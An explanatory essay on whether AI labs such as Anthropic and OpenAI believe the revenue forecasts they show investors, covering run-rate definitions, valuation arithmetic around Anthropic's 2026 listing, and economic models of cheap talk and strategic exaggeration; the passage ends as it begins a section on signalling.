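# Whether AI labs believe the revenue targets they show investors

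## What are these revenue targets, and what would make one sincere?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has no publicly traded shares. Anthropic makes Claude and joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. Both raise outside money to pay for computing power years before the matching sales arrive. The people who might supply that money want to know what the company will earn later, so the labs show them revenue targets. A *revenue target* here is any figure for future revenue that a company sets or shows, whatever its status.

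Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to the stock-market filing covered in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). In August 2026, *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company was projecting roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, about forty times its 2025 revenue. Either the people behind that projection think something extraordinary is about to happen to their business, or they have other reasons for showing it to investors, or both.

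Private investors saw Anthropic's projections well before the public saw any accounts, according to The Information's *What Anthropic's IPO Investors Want to Know*. Bankers then use such projections to set a price. Four people told Wang that bankers and investors were working with *forward multiples*, which divide a company's value by its forecast revenue for a future year. Lenders need to judge whether a lab can pay them, and so do chip makers and cloud companies, because the labs sign *compute commitments*, contracts to buy or rent computing capacity in future years. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all of them for computing, came to $900.9 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and about half of that falls before the end of 2030. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing and resell its models. Staff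 also have an interest in the projections, since the lab pays them partly in stock.

Bank analysts read the labs' figures and also make their own. Goldman Sachs is the first bank on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Goldman's analysts expected Anthropic's revenue to be about $685 billion by 2030. The analysts' employer was helping to sell the shares, and their forecast is no evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. The press sees most of these figures only when somebody leaks them.

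### Numbers that reports mix up

A *run rate*, or annualized revenue, measures current revenue by scaling up a recent short period to twelve months. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes Anthropic's method, which multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. At the end of October 2026, this gave about $81 billion. Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in revenue in the quarter to the end of September, and four such quarters would come to about $68 billion.

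A growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year, and fast growth makes the gap very large. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, nearly double its revenue for that year. There is also no standard way to calculate a run rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, points out that the period being annualized can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its own.

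Run rate is easy to confuse with annual revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* put OpenAI more than four times ahead of Anthropic by comparing the $20 billion OpenAI expected for the end of 2025 with Anthropic's most optimistic forecast for that year, $4.7 billion. But the $20 billion was a run rate and the $4.7 billion was revenue over twelve months. Anthropic's goal for its own run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to *Anthropic projects $70B in revenue by 2028* (Bellan, 2025), so OpenAI's expected run rate was a little over twice Anthropic's.

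Companies also forecast in scenarios. The *base case* is the outcome a company presents as most likely, and the *best case* is what it forecasts if things go very well. In early 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic forecast revenue for that year of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its best case. So two people could both quote "Anthropic's forecast" correctly and give figures that differ by a factor of two.

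A few months later The Information reported those two figures alongside OpenAI's "goal" of $13 billion for the same year. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, but a manager can set a goal to guide decisions without thinking it the most likely result. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have called the $13 billion a goal or whether the reporters chose that word.

An *investor forecast* is a revenue figure for a future period that a company gives to people who may supply capital, credit or computing power. An *internal outlook* is the figure managers use among themselves to plan spending and judge results. The two may or may not come from the same spreadsheet. Stanciuc describes the $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 as Anthropic's "internal forecasts". Wang, who reported it first, wrote only that the company "is projecting" it, in an article about how Wall Street was pricing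 the shares. It is unclear from the reports whether managers plan their spending on that number. If they do, it is much better evidence of what they believe than if it exists only for bankers.

A revenue target also depends on when it was made. A *forecast vintage* is the forecast for a given year as it stood on a given date. For 2028, Anthropic's 2025 vintage was $70 billion at most, and its August 2026 vintage was $190 billion or more. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the earlier number was a best case and the later one became public without a label saying whether it was too.

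The last of these confusions comes from two ways of recording revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a lab's model through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. *Gross revenue* counts the full $100, with the $20 listed as an expense. *Net revenue* counts only the $80 that the lab keeps. The lab has the same $80 either way. Citing the accounting professor Francine McKenna, Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic records the full amount, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

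Whether a lab reports revenue gross or net depends on its role in the sale, meaning who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Accountants call this the principal-versus-agent question, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators would look closely at Anthropic's answer. The choice also changes a target. If a lab forecasts $100 billion gross and half its sales go through partners on those invented terms, its net forecast is $90 billion. In October 2026 this difference in method reduced OpenAI's reported run rate from $70 billion to $50 billion.

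### Five kinds of target

A figure is *sincere* when it matches what the lab's managers expect, given whether they present it as likely, as possible, or as a goal. How they present it matters most. Imagine a lab whose managers privately think 2028 revenue is as likely to be above $40 billion as below it, and has a one-in-ten chance of being $70 billion or more. They could publicly present any of the following.

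| Kind of target | Figure shown | Presented as | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest central expectation | $40 billion | what the lab expects | Yes |
| Honest success scenario | $70 billion | what could happen if things go very well | Yes |
| Stretch goal | $70 billion | a mark for staff to aim at | Yes |
| Knowingly inflated figure | $70 billion | what the lab expects | No |
| Figure set low on purpose | $30 billion | what the lab expects | No |

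The same $70 billion appears in three of the rows, so an outsider who has only the number cannot tell which kind of target it is. A high figure is *inflated* only if the company set it above what it expects and presented it as its expectation. A low-set figure is below what the company expects, but is also presented as its expectation. A company that must report results every quarter may prefer to promise $30 billion and beat it.

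A manager could honestly give any of three figures as "what we expect", because uncertainty about growth is usually lopsided, with a long tail of very good outcomes. If the invented managers' beliefs follow the standard curve for this (a lognormal distribution), the most likely outcome is about $33 billion, the median is $40 billion, and the probability-weighted average is about $44 billion.

Real executives rarely talk this precisely. Fortune (2026) reported that in a December 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called passing OpenAI's revenue within a year "maybe even the most likely world". He was stating a central expectation, and a fairly bold one, but the "maybe" left him some room to be wrong.

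The sincerity of a success scenario is harder to judge. "Could reach $70 billion" is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand, so an author who gives no odds can hardly be wrong, and an outsider can hardly show that the author was insincere. But most listeners will assume that a scenario in a pitch to investors has a reasonable chance of happening. If the managers privately think it has almost none, the presentation misleads even though every word of it is defensible. Stretch goals can also mislead. A stretch goal is honest when shown to the sales team as a goal, but it becomes an inflated figure if someone copies it into an investor presentation without its label, possibly without intending to inflate anything.

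Some executives believe revenue targets that a neutral forecaster would not. Suppose a lab's chief executive thinks $70 billion is the likeliest result, while a neutral forecaster with the same sales data would say $40 billion. People who start AI companies mostly expect AI to sell, and presenting a number to dozens of investors makes it easier to believe. By the definition above, the $70 billion figure is sincere even though it is far too high, and nobody has lied to the investor who loses money on it. A missed target therefore doesn't show that the lab was insincere, and a lab can meet a target by luck even if it never believed the figure.

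Whether a lab believes a revenue figure and whether it chose the figure for its effect are separate questions, though arguments about the labs often confuse them. A lab may do both if it has an honest base case and an honest best case, and opens its presentation with the best case because that one raises more money. A finance team believes the outlook it uses to decide how many servers to rent, but doesn't choose it to impress anyone. A lab that inflates a figure chooses it for its effect without believing it. Sometimes an analyst fills the 2030 column of a financial model by copying last year's growth rate across, and the result ends up on a slide even though nobody particularly believes it or picked it to impress investors.

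A lab that needs money may still sincerely believe its revenue target, since managers who expect enormous growth need money too. But the need gives the lab a reason to choose its most attractive number, which makes the figure weaker evidence of what the lab believes. A revenue figure for three years ahead is close to what economists call *cheap talk*, a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot check, so a lab could state the figure whether or not it believed it.

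### How a best case becomes "the forecast"

In the autumn of 2025 The Information ran a story under a headline beginning "Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue". According to the story's first sentence, Anthropic had raised its "most optimistic" growth forecasts and projected "as much as $70 billion" in 2028. Both phrases indicate that the number was an upper limit, but the headline left them out.

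Other outlets then picked up the story. Bellan at TechCrunch used nearly the same headline and kept "as much as" in her opening line, but she wrote that Anthropic "expects" to generate the money. The Decoder wrote of "plans" and an "ambitious target", and printed a table running from $4.7 billion in 2025 to $70.0 billion in 2028. The table included growth rates for each year but no base case. Near the end, the article uses "most optimistic" to describe the 2025 figure in its comparison with OpenAI. None of these writers made the number up, but a reader who saw only the table would reasonably conclude that Anthropic's managers expected $70 billion, and would later judge them against it.

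For 2025, the optimistic case was double the base case. If the same ratio held for 2028, the base case behind the $70 billion was $35 billion. That is a guess, and the gap between scenarios tends to widen for later years, but it gives an idea of how much leaving out two words can change what a target means.

Sometimes the first report is itself the source of the ambiguity. Muppidi wrote in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that Anthropic projected sales of "as much as $18 billion" for 2026 and that they "will hit $55 billion" in 2027. The 2026 figure is plainly an upper limit. The 2027 figure could be a base case, or it could be another upper limit if "as much as" was meant to apply to both years.

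Most of these numbers came from people the reporters did not name. The $70 billion figure came from one person with knowledge of Anthropic's finances, and the $190 billion to $200 billion range came from two. Such a source could be an executive, a banker selling the shares, an investor who already holds some, or one who looked at the documents and declined to invest. Several of these people would benefit if a large number became public, and sources choose which parts of a document to describe. TechCrunch and The Decoder were both relaying The Information, so all three articles rely on one person's account of a document that readers have not seen.

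Outsiders can at least check leaks about current sales against later disclosures. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relied on a single source for its claim that the run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July. Ehsan's calculation from Anthropic's later filing, about $71 billion at the end of September, is consistent with that. But the filing included no forecast, so outsiders can't check the 2028 projection in the same way or find out whether it was a base case.

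## How does a forecast support the valuation a lab is asking for?

Investors can price an established company by multiplying this year's profit by what stock investors pay per dollar of profit at similar companies. This method doesn't work for Anthropic, which had an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025. Investors instead do the same calculation for a future year, and they usually have to start from the company's own forecast.

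### Pricing a company without steady profits

Byers and Chien (2019), in *Teaching Note on Valuation of High-Technology Ventures*, teach Stanford students how to value a company from its forecast. The investor picks a year, usually three to five years away, and multiplies the company's forecast profit for that year by the price-to-earnings ratio of similar public companies. This gives a guess at what the company will be worth by then. She then works back to a present value, using the yearly return she wants for waiting and for the risk of losing her money.

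In one example, a start-up needs $500,000 and expects a profit of $1 million in its fifth year. Similar companies trade at 15 times profit, so the start-up would be worth $15 million then. The investor wants a return of 50% a year, so her $500,000 has to grow to about $3.8 million over the five years. That is 25.3% of $15 million, so she asks for 25.3% of the shares, which values the whole company at about $2 million today.

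Now suppose the founder had forecast $2 million for year five, and the investor had accepted it. The investor would ask for 12.7% of the shares, and the founder would keep an extra eighth of the company because of that one number.

Labs have little profit to forecast over the next few years, so bankers use revenue:

value today = forecast revenue × multiple ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years

The multiple and the yearly return are also matters of judgement. In *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-up Firms*, Damodaran lists typical target returns of 50 to 70% a year for start-ups and 25 to 35% for companies about to go public, and complains that it is unclear how these rates account for the risk of failure. He considers the method more "forward pricing" than valuation, because the multiple comes from the prices of similar companies today.

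Bankers often skip the last step and quote today's forward multiple, which makes any growing company look cheaper. In Damodaran's figures, the delivery company DoorDash was worth 14.9 times its 2020 revenue and 5.95 times its forecast revenue for 2030. The price is the same in both, but the second multiple is lower because it uses a revenue figure that assumes ten years of growth.

### The sum for Anthropic's listing

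Anthropic began marketing its shares on November 10, 2026, at prices that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. The midpoint of its projected revenue range for 2028 is $195 billion, so investors paying the top price would pay about 7.2 times 2028 revenue. The table compares the $195 billion with other revenue figures an investor could have used. The table's 2026 figure comes from Goldman Sachs's analysts, as relayed in *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (Bao 鲍, 2026).

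| Revenue figure | Amount | $1.4 trillion as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate announced in May 2026 | $47 billion | 30 |
| Goldman's forecast for 2026 | $52 billion | 27 |
| Run rate in October 2026 | $81 billion | 17 |
| Anthropic's projection for 2028 | $195 billion | 7.2 |
| Goldman's forecast for 2030 | $685 billion | 2.0 |

At 7.2 times forecast 2028 revenue, each extra $10 billion in the forecast supports about $72 billion of value, more than twice what Anthropic sold in the first nine months of 2026. The projection reported in the press was a range $10 billion wide.

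A multiple of 7.2 doesn't include the return that investors want. If they want 25 to 35% a year for two years, Anthropic has to be worth $2.2 trillion to $2.6 trillion by late 2028, or 11 to 13 times that year's revenue. Even a 10% annual return would require 8.7 times revenue. Buyers in 2028 will pay that much only if they expect a lot more growth afterwards, so the asking price depends on years that the forecast doesn't cover.

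The bankers compared Anthropic with companies that the market already valued very highly. According to Wang, the software company Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare at 41.6 times. If Goldman's figure of $52 billion for Anthropic's 2026 revenue was about right, a $1.4 trillion valuation was only about 27 times revenue, so a banker could have defended it without mentioning 2028.

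Even so, using a later year has a practical advantage, because a multiple of current revenue can go out of date in weeks, which makes it little help in setting a price. *Anthropic's $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that six backers expected a $2 trillion listing, which was 43 times Anthropic's last disclosed revenue, a $47 billion run rate from May. By the end of July the run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), which lowered the multiple to 31 at the same price.

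Other companies had also asked investors to look far ahead. Wang's sources said that backers of Cerebras, which makes AI chips, cited revenue expectations for 2028 before it listed in 2026, and that SpaceX's projections ran to 2029 before its listing in June. Bankers then used SpaceX as one of the comparisons for Anthropic, so the multiple they took from it already reflected a forecast of SpaceX's revenue several years out. Once investors have seen other companies' projections for 2028 and 2029, a lab that shows them only next year's revenue will look small.

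Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the marketed range of $70 to $78, for a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That is 7.7 times revenue in the same 2028 projection. Nobody reported a new projection that week, so the extra $100 billion or so probably came from demand for the shares.

### Running the sum backwards

Someone who wants a particular valuation can work backward from it to the forecast. At 7.2 times revenue, a $2 trillion valuation needs a 2028 forecast of about $278 billion. From Goldman's $52 billion for 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 131% a year to reach that figure, compared with 94% a year to reach $195 billion. Both rates look modest after a year in which revenue grew about elevenfold, so a finance team could use the higher one and defend it.

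An outsider can't tell whether a company derived the price from the forecast or the forecast from the price, because the finished spreadsheet contains the same forecast, multiple and price in either case. People probably go back and forth. The bankers say what price they think investors will accept, the finance team works out how much growth that price would require, and both adjust until everyone involved is willing to defend the numbers. A dated draft from before the price talks began would help to settle the question, but investors don't usually see one.

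The public record contains only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't derive its forecast from its price. In August the press reported a projection of $190 billion to $200 billion and the backers' hopes for a $2 trillion valuation, about 10 times the projection. By November the asking price was $600 billion lower, but reporters were still quoting the same projection. If Anthropic had derived the forecast from the price, the forecast should have changed too. But it's also possible that Anthropic chose the number in the summer to support a $2 trillion price and then had no reason to cut it, or that it showed investors a newer number that never leaked.

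The Oxford finance professor Ludovic Phalippou thinks people learn little from working in either direction. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he notes that some observers manage to justify $1 trillion and others $1.5 trillion. He suspects the difference comes from whether they assume growth of 3% or 3.5% a year in perpetuity. He argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics for a company whose main product is only a few years old.

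### Goldman's forecast and New Constructs' valuation

Goldman's analysts were more optimistic about revenue than Anthropic was. According to Bao, they expected $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and $685 billion in 2030. Bao gives no figure for 2028, but a constant growth rate between 2027 and 2029 would put it at about $245 billion, a quarter more than Anthropic's own projection. At 7.2 times revenue, that would support a price of nearly $1.8 trillion and make $1.4 trillion look cheap. The analysts also expected an operating loss of $40.4 billion in 2027, and no full year of positive free cash flow (the cash left after investment) until 2030.

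Banks that lead a share sale earn more when they sell more shares at a higher price. American rules forbid banks from tying an analyst's pay to a particular deal, but Goldman's analysts still knew whose shares their employer was selling. They also gave these figures to a potential investor in a spoken briefing, without a published report that outsiders could check. The forecast could still be right, and Anthropic had by then grown faster than many cautious forecasts predicted.

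The investment research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic far lower. Its *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks before the public prospectus and relied on leaked accounts. Mawson (2026) reports the firm's calculations in *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts*. Anthropic would need about $3.6 trillion of revenue by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. If revenue grew by 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and 36% a year from 2028, the company would be worth $1.1 trillion. If growth from 2028 were instead 20% a year, it would be worth $144 billion.

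Those assumptions put revenue at about $101 billion in 2027 and between $121 billion and $137 billion in 2028. New Constructs therefore disagreed with Anthropic about both the forecast and what the revenue was worth. Its own valuation is also very sensitive to the later growth rate, since cutting that rate from 36% to 20% removes 87% of the value.

New Constructs predicted that the labs would "struggle to ever squeeze a penny of profit" from AI revenue. The prospectus then showed an operating profit of $974 million for the June quarter, although Goldman's analysts expected large losses to return. I put more weight on New Constructs' doubts about growth, which others shared. ION Analytics described a scenario in which business customers switch to cheaper models, Anthropic fights a price war with Google and OpenAI over the remaining customers, and $200 billion in 2028 is no longer feasible.

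### Reasons to show a high figure, and reasons to show a low one

A higher valuation lets a company raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake. Anthropic was seeking up to $90.4 billion, including a private sale of shares to Google, Nvidia and others. That is 6.5% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, but 12.9% of one worth $700 billion. A high forecast also makes employees' stock look more valuable and reassures the suppliers building data centres for a customer whose credit rating, BB+, is one step below investment grade.

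Labs also have reasons to show investors a low forecast, though these get less attention. A lab that raises money every year will meet many of the same investors again, so a high forecast that wins a good price in one round can lower the valuation in the next if the lab misses it. Byers and Chien include "Have they met their business and financial targets?" among the questions investors should ask, and they advise founders to set realistic milestones so that each round can take place at a higher valuation than the last.

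Listing on the stock market makes missing a forecast more damaging. A private lab can explain a bad year privately to a few dozen investors, but a listed one publishes its results every quarter, and investors compare them with analysts' forecasts. Douglas Skinner and Richard Sloan found in *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns* (2002) that growth companies' shares fall especially sharply after disappointing earnings. A newly listed company has no record of good quarters to reassure investors, so its managers have a strong reason to promise a little less in the first year than they expect to deliver.

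Anthropic's founders could lose far more from a missed forecast than they could gain from an inflated one. Each of the seven co-founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the listing, which Bao puts at about 1.5% of each one's holding. If an inflated forecast raised the listing price by 10%, each founder would receive an extra $25 million. If a missed forecast later lowered the price by 10%, each would lose about $1.6 billion on the shares they kept. The company's incentive is different, because a 10% higher price would raise about $9 billion more from the same number of shares.

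These motives can coexist because they apply to different years. Investors will check a figure for the current quarter within months, but nobody can check one for 2030 until 2031. A company that wanted both a high valuation and a first year that met its targets would forecast cautiously for the near years and save its ambitious figures for later ones.

Goldman's forecast was slightly below Anthropic's existing pace for the quarter investors would see first, but its forecast for 2030 was thirteen times the 2026 total. Anthropic sold about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so Goldman's forecast of $52 billion for the year leaves $18.8 billion for the last quarter. October's annual run rate of $81 billion would bring in about $20 billion in a quarter without further growth.

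Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki found in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004) that analysts tended to start with optimistic earnings forecasts and lower them as the earnings announcement approached, until the company could beat them. The pattern was strongest when the company or its insiders were about to sell stock.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

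A forecast can affect how much revenue a lab earns. Revenue depends partly on how much computing power the lab can buy, which depends on how much money it can raise. If investors believe the forecast, they supply the money. The lab then buys computing power to serve more customers and train better models, and its revenue rises towards the forecast.

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert argues that when the future is truly uncertain, people can't calculate the odds of each outcome, so they invest based on a picture of the future and act as if it were going to come true. He calls these pictures "fictional expectations", though they need not be false and nobody need be lying. An investor goes along with a business plan for 2028 much as a reader goes along with a novel, except that the investor puts money in and changes his mind when the facts contradict the plan.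 A shared picture also gets strangers to act together. If chip makers, builders and lenders all expect enormous demand for AI, they will between them create the capacity to meet it. Beckert adds that companies know this and compete to shape what others expect.

On this view, a manager can sincerely believe that revenue will reach $195 billion if the lab raises the money she is asking for. If she also expects to raise it, she can honestly present $195 billion as her forecast. The figure is inflated if she thinks revenue would fall short even with all of that money.

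Anthropic's listing gives rough numbers for how strong the effect could be. If the company added $10 billion to its 2028 forecast and investors believed it, then at 7.2 times revenue its value would rise by $72 billion, and selling the same 6.5% of the shares would raise about $4.6 billion more. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, found that computing costs had fallen to 48% of quarterly revenue. At that ratio, $4.6 billion would cover the computing for about $9.7 billion of sales, nearly the $10 billion added to the forecast.

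That result depends on generous assumptions. The lab would have to spend all the new money on computing and have it running by 2028. The money would cover only one year of that computing, so the lab would have to find another $4.6 billion to earn the same revenue in 2029.

Above all, customers have to want the extra computing at today's prices. New Constructs cites an index of what users pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that labs bill for. The index fell by more than half between late May and the end of August 2026, from $2.04 to $0.97. If the price of a token halves but the cost of producing it doesn't fall, the same computing power earns half as much.

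There is good evidence that a shortage of computing power holds Anthropic back. Mawson quotes the research firm AG Dillon, which called it the company's defining constraint and argued that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI after running short. But Damodaran listed limited computing capacity as only one of three reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, along with OpenAI's gains in market share and some businesses' move to cheaper open models. More money directly relieves the shortage but does much less about the other two problems, especially since OpenAI is also raising money on its own forecasts and the two labs compete for some of the same customers.

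The process can also reverse if revenue falls visibly short of the forecast. Investors lower their expectations, the share price drops, and the lab raises its next round on worse terms or not at all. It then buys less computing power and sells less, while its existing compute commitments still fall due.

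## When should an investor believe a forecast from someone who wants money?

A lab knows its own business better than investors do, and it gains when they expect high revenue. Since the 1970s, economists have studied such situations with small mathematical models in which a speaker knows something and a listener has to act on the speaker's claim. Each model specifies how much the speaker loses by making a false claim, and whether the listener should believe the speaker depends mostly on that loss.

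### Forecasts that cost nothing

If a lab wants the highest valuation it can get and will never be penalized for a false claim, investors learn nothing from its forecast. Smith proves this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, a set of Stanford course slides. If investors paid more after hearing "$200 billion" than after hearing "$100 billion", every lab would say "$200 billion", including those that expected half as much. Investors could no longer use the claim to tell strong labs from weak ones, so they would have no reason to pay more for it. They would ignore the figure and pay what an average lab is worth, an outcome economists call *babbling*.

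*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when the speaker and the listener want similar but not identical things. The listener wants to act on the truth, and the speaker wants her to act as if the truth were somewhat better than it is. A lab might be in this position if it wants a good price for its shares this year but doesn't want investors to expect so much that next year's results disappoint them. Investors can then believe the lab about broad ranges, but not about exact figures.

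In the standard example, the truth θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener picks a number as close to θ as she can, and the speaker would like her to pick θ + b, where b is the speaker's bias. The speaker can make at most N different claims that the listener will believe, where N is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, three claims pass the test (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6) and four fail it (2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2). The cut-offs between the three claims are at i/N − 2bi(N − i), or about 0.13 and 0.47.

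Suppose the range from 0 to 1 represents 2028 revenue from zero to $400 billion. The lab then wants investors to expect $20 billion more than the lab itself expects.

| What the lab expects | Its claim | What investors then expect |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $53 billion | "low" | $27 billion |
| $53 billion to $187 billion | "middling" | $120 billion |
| $187 billion to $400 billion | "high" | $293 billion |

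A lab that expects $100 billion wants investors to expect $120 billion, which is what they expect when it makes the middle claim. It won't claim "high", because investors would then expect $293 billion, far more than it wants. It can't credibly give its exact figure either. If investors believed exact figures, the lab would say $120 billion. Investors would learn to subtract $20 billion, so the lab would say $140 billion, and the figures would keep rising until investors could learn nothing from them.

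Each category is $80 billion wider than the one below it, so the highest claims are the vaguest. The extra width stops labs near a cut-off from moving up. A lab that expects $187 billion would like investors to expect $207 billion, which is halfway between the averages of the top two categories, $120 billion and $293 billion, so it gains nothing by claiming the higher one. If the top category were narrower, its average would be lower and the lab would claim it. A lab that expects $195 billion therefore makes the same claim as one that expects $390 billion. An investor who took the model literally would conclude from Anthropic's projection of $190 billion to $200 billion only that its expected revenue is somewhere in the top category.

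As the bias grows, the lab can credibly use fewer categories. Once b reaches 0.25, which is $100 billion in this example, even two categories fail the test and the lab is babbling again. Nobody outside a lab knows its b, but a lab that can't pay its computing bills without new money probably wants the highest price it can get, in which case investors should ignore its forecast.

The main objection to applying this model to labs is that false claims can hurt the labs that make them. The model assumes a lab makes one claim, but real labs go back to investors repeatedly, and an investor who loses money on a false claim may sue. Smith thinks few statements by listed companies are free of such risks. He also notes that if a manager holds back because she fears for her credibility, she expects lying to hurt her, which calls for a different model.

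A company's public claim can be more believable when a rival is also listening. Smith describes a 1994 model by Frank Gigler in which a company has to raise a fixed sum by selling stock before it competes with another company. If it reports strong demand, its shares sell for more, but the rival produces more and cuts into its profits. The company therefore has reasons both to overstate and to understate demand, so investors and the rival can sometimes believe a public report that neither would believe in private. AI labs also compete, and their forecasts leak. But labs usually show their forecasts to investors in private first, and a high forecast could also hurt a rival by drawing investors away from it.

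### Exaggeration that everyone expects

Suppose every lab adds 30% to its revenue forecast and investors know it. A lab that expects 100 shows 130, and investors divide by 1.3 to get back to 100. If one lab instead shows its true forecast of 100, investors can't tell that it is different, so they divide by 1.3 again and value it as if it expected 77, almost a quarter less than if it had inflated its forecast like the others.

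*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) makes this argument about managers who inflate their current earnings. Stein compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off. The managers would all prefer that nobody inflated earnings, but that wouldn't last, because if investors took every figure at face value, any manager could raise her share price by adding 30% to her earnings figure. Stein was arguing against economists who reasoned that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying."

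Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a Duke University course, reduces the argument to a few symbols, with a fixed amount of exaggeration in place of a percentage. A manager knows that her company is worth v and reports v + b. The exaggeration costs her ½cb², where c measures how costly it is to lie. Investors expect an exaggeration of b̂ and subtract it, so the manager chooses b to make this as large as possible:

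v + b − b̂ − ½cb²

She can't change what investors expect, so each extra unit of exaggeration raises the price by one unit. It also costs her cb, so she stops at b = 1/c. Investors can do the same calculation, so b̂ is also 1/c. If c is 1/30, a manager whose company is worth 100 reports 130 and gets a price of 100. The exaggeration costs her 15, and the price is no higher than the company's worth. If she had reported 100, investors would have paid 70.

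Stein's managers do something more harmful than write down a larger number. They raise this year's earnings at the expense of later ones in ways outsiders can't see, for example by spending less on looking after clients. How much they sacrifice depends on the share of their stock they are about to sell (π), the yearly return investors require (r), and the fraction of a change in this year's earnings that investors expect to last (α). The manager keeps going until one more dollar of earnings today costs the company this much next year:

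(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

With a required return of 10% and an α of one half, a manager who sells nothing gives up $1.10 next year for the last dollar today, which is the efficient amount. One who sells 5% gives up $1.45, and one who sells 20% gives up $2.75. Stein argues that a company that has to issue new stock is under the same pressure. A lab could offer customers a discount to sign up just before a funding round, which would raise its run rate but reduce later sales.

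Expected inflation is strategic, because the lab chooses 130 by predicting how investors will read it. It doesn't deceive those investors, because they discount the figure and end up believing the truth. But the inflated figure misleads anyone who doesn't know to discount it, such as an employee working out what her stock is worth or someone who sees it in a headline.

An investor who discounts every lab's target by the same amount will misjudge some labs if they inflate by different amounts and she doesn't know which lab does what. Suppose half of them add 10% to the revenue they expect and half add 50%, and one lab of each kind shows her a target of 130. The first expects about 118 and the second about 87. If she assumes the average inflation of 30%, she estimates 100 for both, which undervalues the first lab and overvalues the second.

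Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled this in 2000 by assuming that investors don't know how much a manager cares about the share price. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, explains that investors then correct for the exaggeration they expect, which is right on average but wrong for particular companies. They also react less to every report. For each extra unit in the report, the price rises by β, which in Jiang's simplified version satisfies

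β = V / (V + (β/c)²X)

V measures how much companies differ in value, and X measures how much managers differ in their motives. If V and c are both 1 and investors know the managers' motives, X is 0 and β is 1, so the price moves one-for-one with the report. β falls to 0.68 when X is 1 and to 0.5 when X is 4. With X at 4, an extra $10 billion in a forecast raises what investors expect by only $5 billion, even if the lab added it honestly.

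*How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) points out that learning more about managers' motives can have a side effect for investors. When investors understand those motives better, prices react more strongly to earnings reports, so managers gain more by exaggerating and do it more. Jiang cites a study of American pay-disclosure rules from 2006 that supports the link between better-known motives and stronger price reactions.

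All these results assume that investors know roughly how much companies exaggerate on average. Smith defends the assumption by pointing to seasoned investors, who have read many companies' earnings reports. But investors in AI labs have been able to check few long-range forecasts against results. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold in 2025, and nobody could have known from experience whether to cut a forecast for such a company by 30% or raise it.

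The models also assume that investors want the right answer, but some investors have reasons not to. A fund that already owns shares in a lab benefits if the next investor believes the forecast. A fund manager who fears missing the AI boom may prefer not to look for reasons to stay out. If enough of these investors join a round, they may pay for the full 130. The lab's exaggeration then raises its share price, and investors overpay if they copy the others without checking the forecast.

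### Signals that cost more to fake

An investor can also watch what a lab does. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that an action can reveal what somebody privately knows only if a person with good news loses less by taking it than a person with bad news. If both would lose the same amount, either both will take it or neither will, so an observer learns nothing.

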